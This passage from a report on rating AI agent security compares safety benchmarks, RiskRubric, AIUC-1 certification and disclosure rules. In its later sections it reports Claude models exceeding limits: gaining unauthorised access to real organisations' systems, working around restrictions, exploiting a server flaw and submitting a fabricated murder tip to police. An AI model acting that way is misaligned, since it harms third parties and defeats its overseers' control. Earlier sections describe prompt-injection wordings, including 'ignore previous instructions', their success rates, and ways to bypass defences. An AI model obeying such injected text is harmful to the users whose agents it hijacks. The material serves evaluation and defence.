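Four unrelated rankings would give a W of about 0.25 on average after the correction. The printed scores therefore show slightly less agreement than expected by chance, while the reversed scores would show moderate agreement. The strongest rank correlation between any two of the benchmarks, −0.53 for AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, would become +0.53.

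Much of the agreement in the reversed version comes from one model, Grok 4.20, which would be the least safe of the 11 on all four benchmarks. The other ten all score 0% on InjecAgent, so that benchmark can't rank them. Without Grok, W for the remaining three benchmarks would be about 0.48, compared with an average of 0.33 for unrelated rankings, and that gap could easily be chance.

The reversal is likely but unconfirmed. Li and colleagues have released their experiment files, so anyone could settle the question by checking whether a run where the attack clearly succeeded has a high or low security score. Until someone does, their W of 0.10 is weak evidence that safety benchmarks contradict each other.

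The study's samples are also small, with only 50 AgentHarm tasks per model. GPT-5.4 had a harm score of 4%, with a margin of error from 1% to 13%, and GLM-5.1 had 12%, with a margin from 6% to 24%. Some of the differences in rank are probably noise, which would lower the agreement between benchmarks even if they measured the same thing.

### Capability rankings agree more than safety rankings

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks tested capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested aspects of safety such as bias and refusal. The team labelled each benchmark with the concept it was meant to measure, calculated the correlation between every pair of rankings, and checked whether benchmarks with the same label agreed more than those with different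 labels.

Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. The labels were broad, so some of the disagreement could be scope divergence, meaning that benchmarks under one label measured different things. For example, one benchmark under "safety detection" is presented as a measure of a model's ability to discriminate on safety, while another is presented as a content safety dataset.

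Capability rankings agreed much better, but benchmarks with different labels often agreed as strongly as benchmarks with the same label. A model that ranked high on reasoning tended to rank high on knowledge too. This resembles the rater effect in sustainability ratings, where a company's scores in different categories rise and fall together, but here the pattern may reflect a real difference between models, since a generally better model could do better on both kinds of test. A buyer may learn little more from two capability benchmarks with different names than from one.

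In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple-choice questions, agreed more closely than benchmarks about the same concept. A safety test can also measure ability. When models were ranked by their accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, the rankings were closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that recent commercial model releases often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

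The study left out multi-turn tasks, so it tested how models answer single prompts, not how agents act over many steps. Its results still suggest that agent raters should not assume two tests are comparable just because both are called "safety" tests.

### Where tests do agree

Rankings are much more consistent within a single benchmark. Wang and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark's test items into two random halves and compared the models' scores on them. The average correlation was 0.93 for AgentHarm, 0.95 for InjecAgent and 0.98 for R-Judge's measure of how many safe records a model recognised. The low correlations between benchmarks are therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test items. Each model was run on each benchmark only once, so these figures don't show how much its score would vary between runs.

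Rankings can also stay similar across settings. In Li and colleagues' study, the rank correlations between AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and workspace tasks ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. A fifth setting, an expanded workspace, correlated with the others at only about 0.38, but just five models completed it.

This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent raters, since all the settings belong to one benchmark with one scoring method. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing two separate tests of harmful compliance, AgentHarm and StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT is a set of forbidden requests, which they combined with three published jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). After they removed the part of each ranking that general knowledge could predict, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 among 19 models.

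The corresponding figures were −0.11 for R-Judge and StrongREJECT, and 0.21 for InjecAgent and StrongREJECT. Tests of similar behaviour agreed far more than tests of different behaviour, as they should. But the 0.72 is uncertain. Repeating the calculation with different mixes of developers gave a range of 0.17 to 0.97, and two models had no usable AgentHarm result. If both models had scored high on safety, the range would include zero.

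It isn't yet clear whether independent tests of prompt injection agree equally well. Wang and colleagues wanted to compare InjecAgent with AgentDojo, but only five models had AgentDojo results. In Li and colleagues' study, nearly all the models scored 0% on InjecAgent, so a comparison would show very little.

Two safety benchmarks could easily disagree about the same models if they word their attacks differently. Debenedetti and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same malicious tasks with four different introductions.

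| Form of the hidden instruction | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The word "TODO" followed by the task | 4% |
| A request to ignore previous instructions | 5% |
| InjecAgent's wording, which demands strict obedience | 6% |
| An "important message" that appears to come from the user | 58% |

A rater would consider GPT-4o fairly secure after using only the "TODO" version, but not after using the "important message". Even a small change to the message, addressing GPT-4o as Claude, cut the attack's success rate from 46% to 24%.

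Two raters who use the same type of attack can still get different results. In the original AgentDojo paper's main comparison, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 47.7% of the time. Inspect Evals, which uses its own software to run the agent and a later version of the tasks, got 31.4%. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much closer, at 7.3% in the original and 8.5% in Inspect Evals. Both versions rank Claude as more resistant, but the gap between the models is 40 percentage points in the original and 23 in Inspect Evals.

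Public tests may also understate the danger. NIST has tested agents with AgentDojo's standard attacks and with new ones it developed with the UK AI Security Institute. According to Inspect Evals, the new attacks are better but not public, so most raters can't use them.

### Why a model's score doesn't settle a product's rating

All these studies rank models, but a customer buys a product in which other software controls what the model can read and do. To measure how much that software can matter, Debenedetti and colleagues added four defences to GPT-4o, one at a time, and repeated their strongest attack.

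| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 69% |
| Special symbols around tool output, which the model is told not to obey | 42% | 73% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 28% | 86% |
| A detector that stops the agent if it finds an attack | 8% | 41% |
| A filter that limits the agent to the tools its task needs | 7% | 73% |

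With the filter, the model chooses its tools before it reads any outside content. If a user asks for a summary of their emails, the model chooses only the tool for reading email, so a hidden instruction can't make it send an email. The filter can't help when the task itself needs a tool that an attacker can try to misuse, such as access to payments for an agent that must pay a bill. In 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack.

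The detector and the filter blocked about the same share of attacks, but the detector raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. A security score alone would make the two products look equally good.

Defences can also cancel out a large difference between models. With the filter, 6.8% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, about the same as the 7.3% in AgentDojo's published results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with no added defence. A rater who tested only the models would have given them very different scores.

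The AgentDojo attacks were not designed to beat these defences, so the figures may overstate how well the defences work. Debenedetti and colleagues expect that an attacker could defeat the repeated-request defence, for instance by telling the model to ignore any later instructions.

Other design choices can make a product less secure. In Li and colleagues' SafeAgents experiment, attack success on one benchmark rose from 62.5% to 83.7% when several agents under a central coordinator replaced a single agent. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) included 37 real-world applications in its tests and found such applications more vulnerable to prompt injection.

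A rater can use a model's result as a first estimate of how often an attack will succeed against an agent built on it. To rate the product, the rater would have to repeat the attacks on the version customers use, with its own tools, permissions and defences in place.

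## Shared test methods and certification

Raters who use different attacks, settings and scoring rules can disagree even about the same version of an agent. One remedy is a shared method, which two organisations are trying in different ways. The Cloud Security Alliance plans a new version of RiskRubric that would let several companies score AI systems under one set of rules. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, certifies agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and runs the tests itself.

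### RiskRubric's scorecards for models

RiskRubric began in 2025 with scorecards for models, not agents. Sima (2025), in *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, describes a monthly process covering more than 40 models. Each model gets over 1,000 prompts that test its reliability and over 200 adversarial prompts. The Alliance also reviews the model card, which is the developer's published description of the model. The results go into six "pillars":

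- Transparency: what the developer publishes about data sources, training and licence terms.
- Reliability: how much the model's output varies when the test is repeated.
- Security: resistance to prompt injection, jailbreaks and hostile code.
- Privacy: whether the model asks for personal data or leaks its training data.
- Safety: how well its filters stop harmful content.
- Reputation: the model's history and improvement over time.

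Each pillar has its own grade, and a formula combines them into the model's overall score and grade. A single test system produced all the scores, so a flaw in it could affect every model, and there was no second set of results that might reveal the flaw.

### Several scanners under one method

The new version would add that second set. Catteddu (2026) writes in *RiskRubric Updates* that Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk will each run their own test system, or scanner, while the Alliance controls the method. They will also be able to rate agents and MCP servers, programs that connect models and agents to tools and data.

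A scanner must cover all the indicators for at least one type of product, keep its raw test results for auditors and state which version of the method it uses. Its operator must disclose when it scores its own products or an affiliate's. Repeated runs on the same target must give scores that are stable "within reasonable bounds".

Catteddu doesn't say how much variation is reasonable. Meeting even a strict limit would only show that each scanner's scores are consistent across runs. Two scanners could both meet it and still differ by 20 points, if one gave an agent 59, 60 and 61 on three runs and the other gave it 79, 80 and 81.

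The new version also changes the pillars and their weights.

| Pillars | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 25% | 20% |
| Reliability and Privacy | 20% each | 16% each |
| Transparency and Safety | 15% each | 16% each |
| Excessive Agency | not included | 16% |
| Reputation | 5% | dropped |

Excessive Agency concerns whether a product stays within its intended scope. Catteddu explains that Reputation mixed up the vendor's track record with the model's behaviour. This resembles the rater effect in sustainability ratings. Under the old formula, a general opinion of the vendor could directly affect the total, but Reputation's 5% weight limited the effect to five points.

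Dropping the pillar doesn't remove the rater effect from the other five pillars. If a person or a language model has to interpret the test results, they could still score a product more generously because its developer is well known. Scanner operators could reduce this risk by removing names from the records before anyone scores them.

The change of formula can affect an agent's score more than the developer's reputation did. An agent that scores 80 on the five pillars that both versions share, 90 for Reputation and 30 for Excessive Agency would total 80.5 under the old weights and 72 under the new ones. Scanners therefore need to state which version they use. Catteddu adds that the Alliance will adjust the scoring to the type of product, so the final weights for agents may differ from those in the table.

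In June 2026 all this was still planned for launch in the third quarter, and only the model scorecards were in use. The announcements differed on what the new version would cover. Catteddu includes agents, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026) lists only MCP servers as new coverage.

Neither announcement includes two scanners' results for the same target. Such a comparison would be more informative than one between sustainability raters, because RiskRubric's scanners will share a list of indicators from the start. Berg and colleagues had to sort 709 indicators into categories before they could compare sustainability raters. If two scanners tested the same version of an agent and differed by 20 points on Security, most of the gap would have to come from how they tested it. The Alliance could publish each scanner's pillar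 scores next to the combined grade.

It plans instead to publish a confidence index based on how many scanners contributed to a score, which doesn't show whether the scanners agreed. Three scanners could give scores of 64, 65 and 66, or of 40, 70 and 85. Both sets average 65, but a buyer should have much less confidence in the second average.

The scanners may also be less independent of the method than they seem. Tumeryk's chief executive, Rohit Valia, co-wrote the concept paper for the new version, as Tarre (2026) reports in *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring*. Technical standards often rely on companies with relevant experience, but the method may suit Tumeryk's scanner better than a later entrant's.

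### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 applies to a particular agent and leads to a certificate instead of a score. AIUC set out the current rules in its July 2026 *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The standard has 51 requirements in six areas.

| Area | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the data an agent can reach, keep customers' data separate |
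| Security | 10 | Test resistance to attacks, prevent unauthorised actions |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful outputs, test before release |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict tool calls, prevent made-up answers |
| Accountability | 15 | Plan for failures, log the agent's activity |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or weapons |

The standard therefore covers much more than security. Six requirements call for outside testing at least every three months, including tests of prompt injection, tool calls and made-up answers. Many of the others concern policies, plans and records.

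AIUC illustrates the process with an agent that might make an unauthorised refund. An auditor would check that the agent can use only approved payment tools, that its transactions have limits and that the company keeps records of its tool calls. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority.

Some protections are optional. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplemental control, and sandboxes are among the measures a company may adopt. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* notes that a certified agent can lack a sandbox enforced by the operating system. The requirements also depend on what an agent can do and where it operates, so two certified agents may have met different ones.

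### Testers, auditors and insurers

Getting an AIUC-1 certificate typically takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). Sigman works for Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited.

1. AIUC gathers evidence and identifies gaps in the company's controls.
2. AIUC works with the company to close the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent and tests for problems such as data leaks and unsafe tool calls.
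4. An accredited auditor reviews the evidence against the standard.

AIUC then reviews the assessment and issues the certificate. It repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the audit takes place once a year. Other auditors have joined Schellman, including Sensiba and the British standards body BSI. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's role as auditing a company's policies, processes and controls. msaleme's *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?* names the image-generation company Recraft and the automation company UiPath among the certificate holders.

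AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps companies prepare, tests their agents and decides who gets a certificate. A tester that has just helped a company fix its agent may find it awkward to report that the fixes don't work.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points to two further weaknesses. The vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows the audit covers. It also chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. The vendor presumably pays for the audit, which would give the auditor the same incentive that a rating agency has when borrowers pay for their own credit ratings.

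Zeltser notes that AIUC also sells insurance for certified agents. Its founders argue that this gives it a reason to be strict, because it would lose money if certified agents caused losses. How strong that reason is depends on how much of each claim AIUC would pay itself. But the insurance also gives AIUC a reason to certify more agents, since each certificate brings a possible insurance customer.

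In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the established body that governs SOC 2 reports. Their joint offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). An accounting body's involvement could improve discipline among auditors, but it would not by itself make the attacks in AIUC's tests harder or separate AIUC's roles as tester and certifier.

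Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that current approaches to AI audit standards can be harmful. A weak certificate could do harm if it led a buyer to skip limits they would otherwise have placed on an agent's permissions.

### What a pass hides and what it avoids

A buyer can't tell from a pass how narrowly the agent passed. AIUC-1's requirements for testing attacks and tool calls specify how often the tests must happen but not the highest acceptable rate of successful attacks. Suppose a certifier sets the limit at 5% and tries 500 attacks on each of three agents. Each agent would pass with anywhere from 0 to 25 successful attacks.

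| Agent | Successful attacks | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.4% | Pass |
| B | 24 | 4.8% | Pass |
| C | 26 | 5.2% | Fail |

A and B get the same certificate, although attacks succeed 12 times as often on B as on A. C fails, but a buyer who saw the attack success rates would group it with B, because the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

A certificate can also become outdated. AIUC lists many changes that should lead to a new assessment, including a different model, new tools and wider permissions. If a company makes such a change just after a quarterly test and nobody reassesses the agent, the new version could go untested for almost three months. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered.

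Staufer, Yang and colleagues argue in *Audit Cards* (2025) that even rigorous evaluations can offer little insight when companies report them selectively or obscurely. They propose a card that sets out six kinds of context for an audit. In a similar proposal to financial regulators, AIUC recommends recording the exact configuration, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of the tests, and any unresolved findings. Publishing such a record with every AIUC-1 certificate would answer most of a buyer's questions about what the pass covers.

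Pass-or-fail certification has advantages over a single score. A certifier can set a minimum for each important control, so good logs can't make up for a missing sandbox, as they can in the AI Risk Quadrant's defence score. Certification also avoids suggesting that an agent with 71 points is safer than one with 70, when the difference may be noise.

But agreement between certifiers would mean little if most agents passed. Two certifiers that each passed 95 out of 100 agents at random would agree on about 90 of them on average. The pass rate could easily be that high if companies fixed problems before the test or didn't apply when they expected to fail. Researchers would need the underlying test results to find out whether the certifiers assessed agents similarly.

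### Which disagreements each approach can reduce

A shared list of attributes reduces scope divergence, and shared tests reduce measurement divergence. RiskRubric and AIUC-1 provide shared attributes and shared tests to different degrees.

| | RiskRubric's new version | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Scanners share indicators for each type of product | Agents share a standard, but some controls are optional and vendors choose what to include |
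| Measurement | Each scanner can test in its own way | AIUC runs all the technical tests |
| Weight | The Alliance sets the weights | There is no weighted score |

Sustainability ratings suggest that RiskRubric's approach has limits. Berg and colleagues found that shared categories and weights brought six raters' scores only slightly closer together, because the raters still measured the same attributes differently. RiskRubric may do better because its scanners will follow one method from the start. But Catteddu sees variety in test methods as a strength, and as long as each scanner uses its own attacks, their results can differ as much as those of the safety benchmarks.

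AIUC-1 has the opposite problem because it relies on one tester. That tester can apply the same attacks to every agent, which makes the results more comparable, but there are no results from a second tester to check them against. Poor measurements would therefore not show up as measurement divergence.

Neither approach shows that the tests predict harm. AIUC might eventually compare test results with insurance claims, as Marsh McLennan did with Bitsight's ratings of companies. But if the insurance covers only certified agents, there will be no claims data for agents that failed. The comparison could then show whether agents that passed easily had fewer losses than those that barely passed, but not whether the pass mark was set at the right level.

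### How raters can agree and still be wrong

AIUC itself warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence". Raters who share evidence or methods can make the same mistakes.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose raters score agents out of 100, their errors average zero, and the errors have a standard deviation of s. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of r, then:

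- the difference between two raters has a standard deviation of s × √(2 × (1 − r))
- the average of n raters has an error with a standard deviation of s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n).

With three raters and s = 10, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between errors | Typical difference between two raters | Typical error of the three raters' average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 points | 5.8 points |
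| 0.6 | 8.9 points | 8.6 points |
| 0.9 | 4.5 points | 9.7 points |

As raters' errors become more correlated, the raters seem to agree more, but their average becomes less accurate. At a correlation of 0.6, three raters provide only as much information as about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more raters could not bring the typical error below 7.7 points. A confidence index based on the number of scanners would not account for this correlation.

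Public documents are one source of errors that raters share. If a developer's security guide is wrong, adding more raters helps only if some of them test the agent.

Language models that act as judges are another source of disagreement. A test can produce thousands of records of an agent's actions, and a rater may use a language model to decide which ones show a successful attack. On R-Judge, which tests a similar skill, o3-mini recognised only about 55% of the unsafe records.

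Two raters who both used o3-mini would miss largely the same 45 records. If they used two equally accurate judges whose errors were independent, the judges would have only about 20 misses in common and would disagree about another 50 records. People could examine those 50 and correct the mistakes. Raters who used the same judge would agree far more often, but they would have no sign that anything was wrong.

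Real pairs of different judges probably fall somewhere in between, because developers train many models on similar data. A researcher could measure the overlap by comparing two judges' answers record by record. If each missed 45% of the unsafe records and both missed the same 35%, the correlation between their errors would be (0.35 − 0.45²) / (0.45 × 0.55), or about 0.6. Newer judges may make fewer errors than o3-mini, which is an older model, but they could still make the same errors as each other.

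A judge can also lose its independence by seeing other results first, as GPT-5.5 did when it received the scanners' results before judging ClawHub skills. The conditions Catteddu lists for RiskRubric scanners don't require operators to use different judges or measure how often their judges make the same mistakes.

Developers can also create false agreement by tuning their agents to a known test. msaleme offers 209 open-source security tests to help companies prepare for AIUC-1. Such preparation is much more useful if a company fixes the underlying weakness than if it only blocks the wording in the tests. The wording of an attack greatly affected GPT-4o's results on AgentDojo, so a developer could block the wordings in a public test and leave serious weaknesses open. Every rater who used that test would then report the same low rate of successful attacks.

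### Hidden tests and independent evidence

Raters can make tuning harder by keeping some attacks secret, but the secrecy doesn't last long. AIUC tests agents in production, according to Sigman, so a developer that logs its agent's activity could record the attacks and prepare for them next time. Raters therefore have to keep changing the secret attacks.

Changing the test attacks makes results harder to compare over time. If the rate of successful attacks rises from 5% to 8%, the agent may have become weaker or the new attacks may be better. A rater can tell these apart by keeping a copy of the old agent and running the new attacks on both versions. If the attacks succeed 8% of the time on both, the agent hasn't become weaker, but if they succeed 5% of the time on the old version and 8% on the new one, it probably has.

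The same method can reveal whether a developer has tuned an agent to the test. Suppose a developer releases an update, and the success rate of last quarter's attacks falls from 20% to 2%. If new attacks succeed about 20% of the time both before and after the update, the developer has blocked most of the old attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

Outsiders can't check whether the attacks in hidden tests are realistic or the scoring is correct. Raters could publish each set of attacks once they stop using it. RiskRubric requires scanners to keep their raw results, so an auditor could also rescore a sample of them with a different judge and with human reviewers.

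Raters can score some attacks without a judge. AgentDojo uses a program to check whether the attacker achieved their goal, for example whether the agent sent the money. AIUC similarly recommends that financial institutions rely on records of what an agent did, including its tool calls and their results, rather than on the model's explanation of its reasoning. Raters still need judges for less clear-cut outcomes, such as deceptive or harmful advice.

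Agreement between raters is most convincing when they could easily have disagreed. If one team reads an agent's code, another attacks it without seeing the first team's findings, and a third examines insurance claims, they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Three scanners that read the same documents and use the same judge could give much closer scores, but a buyer would learn less from them.

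## Disclosure rules for raters and agent developers

A buyer with several ratings of the same agent can't tell how independent the ratings are without knowing what evidence each rater used. Raters depend on developers for much of that evidence, so disclosure rules can apply to either group. The European Union now has detailed rules for sustainability raters, but they don't cover agent security ratings, and agent developers still decide most of what they publish.

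### What sustainability raters must publish

*Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), which has applied since 2 July 2026, requires most commercial ESG raters operating in the EU to get approval from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and to publish how they produce their ratings. Much of this information would help an investor work out why two ratings differ.

| What raters must publish | Type of divergence it helps to explain |
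|---|---|
| The topics covered, and whether the rating is about risks to the company, its effect on the world, or both | Scope |
| The weights of the environmental, social and governance parts of a combined rating | Weight |
| The industry classification, and whether scores are absolute or relative | Measurement, where raters use different peer groups |
| Data sources, and how the rater estimates missing data | Measurement, where companies leave gaps |

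Raters must normally give separate environmental, social and governance ratings. They may combine the three into a single rating only if they publish the weights.

Subscribers and rated companies get more detail, including the main indicators behind each part of the rating. If a change in method moves a company's rating, the rater must explain why. It must also explain its policy on revising old data, which matters because researchers found that Refinitiv could alter past scores without saying so.

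A company gets at least two working days' notice before its first rating. It can ask for the data about itself, free of charge, and point out factual errors, but it has no say in the method.

### Conflicts of interest and small raters

An ESG rater in the EU may not sell consulting services, issue credit ratings or audit companies' accounts. It may offer insurance, banking or investment services if it runs them separately and takes specific precautions. It must avoid any other service that could create a conflict of interest, and ESMA can order it to end a business relationship that causes one.

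Similar rules for agent ratings would affect existing raters. Adversa AI sells protection for the kind of product it rates, which would probably count as a conflict. AIUC helps companies prepare for its own tests, which resembles consulting, though it could perhaps keep its insurance business with enough separation. But the EU law exempts ESG ratings that are produced only for certification and aren't meant for financial decisions, so a direct copy of it might not cover AIUC.

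Small raters can register with ESMA for up to three years instead of getting full authorisation. They must publish the same information about their methods as large raters, and their business interests must not impair their ratings. But most of the detailed rules on conflicts of interest, including the ban on consulting, don't apply to them during that time. This helps new raters enter the market. The same exemption would be riskier for agent ratings, because a young market may consist largely of small companies that also sell something else.

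It is too early to measure the law's effects. Large raters already in the market had until 2 November 2026 to apply for authorisation, and ESMA can take more than five months to decide.

### What transparency can do about measurement divergence

The regulation lets raters choose their own methods and bars ESMA, the European Commission and national authorities from interfering with those methods or the content of ratings. The European Union's stated reason is that a variety of methods meets the needs of different users and promotes competition.

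Two raters can therefore obey the law and still give the same mining company a 3 and an 8 for water management. Their disclosures might show that one compared it with other mining companies and the other with companies in general. An investor could then decide which comparison was more useful, but the gap between the scores would remain.

Raters also don't have to reveal trade secrets, and the required disclosures don't include a company's score on every indicator. So an outsider could not repeat Berg and colleagues' breakdown of scope, measurement and weight from public information alone.

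The law could do more about plain errors, such as a mistake about who chairs a company's board, because the company can point them out. Disclosure might also bring ratings closer together if raters copied each other's methods, but they could copy a bad one.

In the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), a smaller blast radius lowers an agent's total. Careful buyers can work around this problem because the formula is published, but publishing it didn't fix the problem.

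The European Commission must evaluate the regulation by 2 January 2029, including whether the policy of not interfering with raters' methods has helped improve the quality of ratings.

### What agent developers and their customers disclose

Even a fully transparent rater can't score what a developer withholds. The latest AI Agent Index (Staufer and colleagues), with data up to the end of 2025, found no public information for 56% of its safety entries, compared with about 8% of its other entries, such as features, prices and supported tools. It found published capability benchmarks for nine of the 30 agents, but results from the developer's own safety tests for no more than five.

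The gaps were largest for enterprise platforms, where 66% of the safety entries were blank, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. Moonshot AI and Manus had information in only one. Developers had documented a sandbox or similar isolation for nine agents. Nine agents had no documentation of guardrails against harmful actions.

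Companies that use AI also say little about its risks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. Of the 100 largest, 71 reported at least one measure to reduce AI risks and 68 acknowledged at least one of 24 specific risks, so at least three reported a measure without acknowledging any of those risks.

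An estimated 38% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledged at least one risk, with a margin of error from 30% to 46%. Only 15 of the 100 largest, and an estimated 2.4% of the 1,000 largest, acknowledged security vulnerabilities in AI systems as a risk.

The figure of 71 is weak evidence that these companies are well protected, because they rarely linked a measure to the risk it was meant to reduce. A company could count as having a mitigation because it trains staff in responsible AI, even if its agents follow any instruction they find in an email. The study also covers only public statements by listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as any measures companies haven't announced.

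Existing voluntary reports don't fill the gap. The Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting framework, received reports from 24 organisations in its first round, and reviewers found them hard to compare or verify. The second version of the framework, released in May 2026, has clearer questions and covers agents. But Saeri and colleagues point out that an organisation can still complete it without stating which measure addresses which risk.

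### Incidents that only the developer could find

Records of actual harm would help check what developers disclose, but often only the developer can find the evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar behaviour.

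Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the access. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found four such cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

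In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases, some on US government websites. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, worked around restrictions to reach data, and exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies concerned.

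In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented an eyewitness account and submitted it to a police website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia on 18 July, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The notification email went to a spam folder, and nobody knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its logs 72 days later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

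These incidents happened during Anthropic's own tests and internal use, without an outside attacker, so they are poor evidence of how often attackers take over customers' agents. They are much better evidence about detection, because most of them would probably never have become public if Anthropic had not searched its records and published the results.

A developer that searches carefully can therefore look worse than one that doesn't. If one developer finds 80% of its 10 incidents and another finds 10% of its 40, the first can report eight and the second only four. A rater who compared the two reports would prefer the second developer, which had four times as many incidents.

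Developers can reduce this problem by publishing how much they searched. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Another developer that checked only 1,000 similar runs and found nothing would have a cleaner record, but its true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 1,000, about 70 times Anthropic's.

### Which laws require incident reports

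Few laws require companies to report incidents involving AI. Saeri and colleagues list the main ones as of August 2026.

| Law | Who must report | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Covers serious incidents; the EU has deferred its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of frontier models | Covers critical safety incidents; the reports aren't public |
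| DORA, an EU law on financial companies' IT | Financial companies | Covers major IT incidents, whether or not they involve AI |
| CIRCIA, a US law on critical infrastructure | Many large companies in 16 sectors | Covers cyber incidents; not yet implemented |

The two laws written for AI focus on the developers of the most powerful models. They may not require a company that builds an agent on someone else's model to report that an attacker hijacked the agent. DORA or CIRCIA could cover some of the company's customers, but only in certain industries and for certain incidents.

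The White House also responded to the October cases. The headline of Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) says the White House is requiring AI companies to report security incidents, whereas IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a directive for the companies to secure their systems. A reporting requirement would be more useful to raters, but only if the government published some of the results.

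Without exposing individual victims, authorities could publish the number of incidents for each type of agent, the number of agents in use, and the main causes of the incidents. Raters could not use these totals to score a particular product, but they could use them to check whether they were giving enough weight to the attacks that cause real losses.

### A design for agent ratings

A rating should first name an outcome, such as how often hidden instructions in an email make an agent send private data to an attacker. Raters can then test whether they were right, as credit raters do with defaults. Naming an outcome won't be enough to make raters agree, just as it hasn't been for cybersecurity ratings.

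The rater should also record the agent's exact version and configuration, including its model, tools, permissions and approval settings. This would make it easier to spot mix-ups between versions, like the one in Adversa's profile of Microsoft's consumer Copilot. A reasonable minimum would be to rate the default configuration and one common alternative, such as one with human approval turned off.

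Raters should publish separate scores for resistance to attack, possible damage and defences before any total. The choice of formula for combining them can by itself almost reverse a ranking, as it did with AIRQ's figures. With separate scores, buyers can choose a formula that suits them. If a rater also publishes a total, the EU's rule requiring it to disclose the weights is a good minimum, but buyers also need to know whether a higher total means a safer agent.

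Raters should base part of each rating on tests that use the same attacks, number of attempts, agent settings and scoring program. Otherwise, differently worded attacks could produce very different results, as they did for GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Each rater should also run its own attacks to catch weaknesses that the common tests miss, and report those results separately.

Raters should report the quality of the evidence separately from the performance score. For example, a rater could give an agent's sandbox 3 out of 3 and note that the only evidence is the developer's own documentation. Adversa instead caps the score when the evidence is weak.

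The reason any information is missing should be equally clear. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they could find no public information, "None" when they have confirmed that a feature is absent, and "Not applicable" when it is irrelevant to the agent. According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, similarly requires an organisation to list every control and justify including or excluding it. If agent developers had to do the same, a rater could distinguish a missing sandbox from an undocumented one.

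Every rating should also expire after about three months, or sooner if the developer changes the model, tools or permissions. Models from the same developer can behave differently in similar situations. In Anthropic's July incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, but the difference is reason enough not to transfer a rating from one model to the next. For developers that update their agents every few weeks, a quick repeat of the common tests could renew a rating without a full review.

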